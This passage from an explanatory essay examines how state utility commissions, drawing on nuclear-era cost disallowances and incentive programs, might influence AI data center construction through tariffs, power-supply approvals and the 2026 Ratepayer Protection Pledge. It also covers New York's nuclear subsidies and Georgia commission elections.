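State commissions regulated the utilities that built reactors, but a company that builds an AI data center is usually a customer of a regulated utility. The commission can decide whether the utility may build a power plant to serve the data center, and who pays for the plant and the power lines. It has no authority over what the AI company spends on chips, researchers or training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), because none of that spending enters a utility's rate base. If a training run fails, the company and its investors lose the money, and household electricity bills don't change.

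Electricity is also a small part of the cost of a large data center. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $40 billion on a data center that uses 1,000 megawatts around the clock, and replaces the chips and everything else after five years. That is $8 billion a year. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs another $700 million, or 8 percent of the total. If a commission raised the price of power by half, the company's yearly costs would rise by only 4 percent. Electricity would have to be a much larger share of the total before its price had much effect on whether the company built.

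A shortage of electricity could slow the company far more than high electricity prices. If the utility cannot get permission for a new plant, a finished building full of chips may sit idle without power while the chips lose value. Restricting new power supply is the most promising way to apply the nuclear precedent to AI, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build and the commission can demand proof that each one is needed.

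But an AI company can avoid a commission in ways that a utility in the 1980s could not. Long Island Lighting could not move Shoreham to a state with friendlier regulators, while a company choosing a site for a data center can compare many states. It can also generate its own power, although Ari Peskoe, the Harvard electricity law specialist, told Inside Climate News that companies doing this generally still need an arrangement with a utility so they can use the grid when their own plant isn't working. A commission may therefore keep some influence over a data center with its own power plant, but if only one state is strict, companies could build elsewhere.

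### Special rates for large users

Most state action on data centers concerns who pays for the electricity system. Boak and Daly (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that dozens of legislatures and commissions have moved to make data centers cover the cost of their electricity, including new power plants and transmission upgrades. Florida passed a law in May 2026 that Governor Ron DeSantis said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses.

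A common method is a tariff (a published set of rates and conditions) that applies only to very large users. It can require a data center to pay a minimum amount each month even if it uses little power, sign a long contract, or provide financial security in case it leaves. Without such terms, if a utility builds a plant for a data center that never opens, it will ask its other customers to pay for the plant.

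A contract shorter than the plant's life can leave other customers paying for part of the plant. Suppose the utility builds a $1 billion power plant for one data center and depreciates it over 40 years. If the data center closes after five years, $875 million is still in the rate base. A contract that makes the company pay for 15 years, whether or not it uses the power, still leaves $625 million at the end. The other customers are fully protected only if the contract runs for the life of the plant, the company pays off the balance when it leaves, or another customer needs the power. If nobody needs it, the commission must decide, as with Wolf Creek, who pays for the unneeded capacity.

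The federal government has addressed the problem with a voluntary pledge. In March 2026 Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Three of its five commitments concern cost. The companies agree to build, bring or buy new power supplies and pay their full cost, to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require, and to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states. They will pay those rates for the plants and lines built to serve them "whether they use the electricity or not". The other two cover local jobs and sharing backup generators during shortages.

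The pledge does not specify how long a company must keep paying for power it no longer uses, or who decides what the full cost is. Companies can withdraw at any time. In July the White House expanded it to 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities. The governors promised to carry out its principles only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions".

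A commission can still use the pledge against a company that signed it. Duke was on the July list of utilities that promised to help protect other customers from data centers' costs. DiGangi (2026) reported in *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost* that when the state refused Duke's turbine two months later, its order cited this promise and faulted the company for not establishing to what extent the project was meant to serve data centers.

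Critics doubt that many companies will follow the pledge unless forced to. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told the Associated Press that companies that had signed it were opposing state legislation that would require them to keep their promises. Peskoe said utilities wanted to attract data centers and profit from the boom, so they were not assigning them the full cost of upgrades. In July, a US House committee approved a bill that would make one part of the pledge law by requiring data centers to pay for grid upgrades.

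### Whether higher charges slow construction

Large-user tariffs probably do more to change who pays for the power plants and lines that data centers need than to reduce the number of data centers built. Suppose the 1,000-megawatt data center in the earlier example needs $3 billion of new plants and lines, which cost $375 million in the first year. Ordinary rates would spread half of that over two million other customers, who would each pay about $94 that year. A tariff that charges the data center the whole amount would save them that money but add only about 2 percent to the AI company's yearly costs.

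The tariff can still discourage some projects. A developer that has to commit money before the utility builds has less reason to request power in five states for a data center it will build in only one. Developers with weak financing may drop out. This would make demand forecasts more reliable and prevent some unnecessary power plants. It would have little effect on the companies that spend the most on AI, because they can afford the deposits.

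Ending household payments for data centers could even help companies build them faster, because households would have one less reason to oppose them. The pledge describes large data centers as necessary for American leadership and is meant to make them acceptable to people worried about their bills. When President Trump expanded it in July, he told the executives and governors present that they had to convince their communities.

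Georgia Power has gone further and argued that a data center can lower other customers' bills. In August 2026 it announced an OpenAI data center in Savannah that would need about 3,200 megawatts, and said the project would cut a typical bill by $15 a month. Sanders (2026), in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*, reported that the public got only a heavily redacted contract, without energy prices or construction costs. If two million households saved that amount, OpenAI would have to pay $360 million a year more than it costs to serve the data center, or about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour if the data center ran constantly. An AI company might well pay that for early access to so much power, but outsiders cannot check the claim without the full contract.

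A state that wants to stop data centers has more direct methods than a tariff. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order in July 2026 banning the construction of large ones for a year. A tariff is least effective against companies willing to pay it, but the ban applies to them too.

### Cost and danger

A commission that refuses to pass costs on to customers is responding to a technology's expense, which may have little to do with its danger. New York's commission penalized Long Island Lighting for idle workers and bad generators, among other things. If the company had built Shoreham on budget, the commission would have had no such reason to penalize it, even if an accident there had been just as likely.

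Cost and danger were partly linked for reactors, because federal safety rules added heavily to the cost of plants such as Davis-Besse. So when a commission made shareholders pay for overruns, it sometimes added to the effect of those rules. The price of a data center's electricity has no similar link to what the AI running in it can do, and a dangerous model might need less power than a harmless one.

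The pressure also weakens as a technology gets cheaper. If new chips do twice as much computing with the same electricity, a company limited to 1,000 megawatts can double its computing without a commission's approval. Disallowances also come late. New York took six years to rule on Shoreham, and by then the company had spent most of the money. An AI company could train and release several generations of models in that time.

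Commissions can also affect safety by accident, if the financial pressure they apply changes how companies operate. In the best-documented case, many states by the end of the 1980s were rewarding or penalizing utilities for how well their finished reactors ran, often in place of the usual prudence review of fuel costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (1991) counted 21 such programs, covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Eleven set the reward or penalty with a predetermined formula, based on measures such as how much of its maximum output a reactor produced. The rewards and penalties could reach many millions of dollars.

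This kind of formula gives a utility a reason to keep running a reactor that should be shut down for repairs. Suppose replacing the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs an extra $20 per megawatt-hour, and shareholders have to pay half. A one-week shutdown for a repair costs them $1.7 million. If skipping the repair could lead to a breakdown that closes the reactor for ten weeks, shareholders save money on average by skipping it when the chance of a breakdown is below 10 percent. When the chance is higher, the formula encourages good maintenance. But the calculation leaves out the harm an accident could do to everyone else, so even a well-designed formula can't replace safety inspections.

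The incentive was stronger at Diablo Canyon, where, under the 1988 settlement, the company earned revenue only from the electricity the plant produced. At the illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour used earlier, closing both reactors for a day would have cost the company about $4.2 million in revenue.

Researchers reviewing the programs for the federal agency interviewed state regulators and utilities. Most utilities said the standards had not appreciably changed how they managed their reactors. This is weak reassurance, because a utility would be unlikely to admit to its safety regulator that it had postponed repairs to earn a bonus. Many programs were also too new to have had much effect. The review described how the programs worked so that the agency could consider the safety implications, but it did not measure whether reactors under them had more accidents or violations.

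Its findings are even weaker evidence about disallowances of construction costs, which are one-time losses and don't depend on how a reactor runs afterwards. A utility that has just lost a billion dollars may cut its maintenance budget, but it also needs the reactor to run well to recover the rest of its investment. Putting financial pressure on AI companies could create a similar risk, because a company short of money might cut safety testing, which brings in no revenue, before it cut work on more capable models.

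### How long a commission's position lasts

In 1986 New York's commission kept about a third of the cost of Nine Mile Point 2 off customers' bills, but it has since reversed course. On January 22, 2026, it voted unanimously to make customers keep subsidizing the state's four upstate reactors, including those at Nine Mile Point, until 2049. French (2026) reported in *New York extends nuclear subsidies until midcentury* that the commission acted for reliability and lower emissions, despite the high price for customers.

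The reactors now sell into a competitive wholesale market, where they have struggled to earn enough to stay open. The state began paying them through credits in 2016. The commission capped the new program at $33.4 billion for 3.36 gigawatts of capacity, according to RTO Insider's *N.Y. Extends ZEC Nuclear Subsidies to 2049* (2026). The commission expects to spend about half that, because federal tax credits and rising electricity prices should reduce the payments, according to Energy Central's *New York extends billions in subsidies for nuclear plants in Upstate NY*. If the reactors run at 90 percent of their maximum output for twenty years, the cap allows a subsidy of about 6.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

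These two decisions are more consistent than they look, because in 1986 the commission was dividing the cost of building a reactor, while in 2026 it was deciding whether existing reactors were worth keeping. Their original construction cost was irrelevant to the second question. State officials argued that the state had no good emissions-free replacement for the reactors, which produce 21 percent of its electricity, and that data centers were increasing demand, according to JD Supra's *ZEC 2.0* and Energy Central. The commission's reasons had always been economic, so anyone who had hoped in 1986 that strict cost control would gradually end nuclear power in New York would have been disappointed once the economics changed.

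Voters can also replace the commissioners. In November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, defeated Republican members of Georgia's commission, each with nearly 63 percent of the vote. Amy (2025), in *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents*, reported that Georgia Power had raised bills six times in recent years, partly because of natural gas prices and partly because of construction projects, including the Vogtle reactors. Anger about bills probably mattered, since the Democrats also did well in Republican areas. Turnout was low, and Republicans blamed the result on unusual off-year turnout.

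On November 3, 2026, Hubbard won a full six-year term and another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, won an open seat, which gave their party three of the five seats. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the six increases had added $43 a month to the average household's bill and that outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races. More than $3 million of that came from pro-industry groups supporting Edwards's opponent. The companies a commission regulates and their critics can both have a lot at stake in a single seat. *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) describes similar interest in commission elections across the country.

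The 2026 result is weaker evidence of how voters felt about electricity bills than the 2025 result, because Democrats won every statewide race in Georgia that day. Neither election was a vote on nuclear power. Data centers and gas plants were at least as prominent in the 2026 campaign, and Georgia Power had already frozen its basic rates and lowered bills over the summer.

Hubbard plans to hold hearings on why power costs so much and to scrutinize Georgia Power's rate requests more closely. The new majority will have more influence over spending on data centers and future plants than over Vogtle, because the 2023 settlement already set customers' share of the reactors' construction cost. Tim Echols, who wrote the 2017 motion that let Vogtle continue, was one of the commissioners voters removed in 2025, when both reactors were already running.
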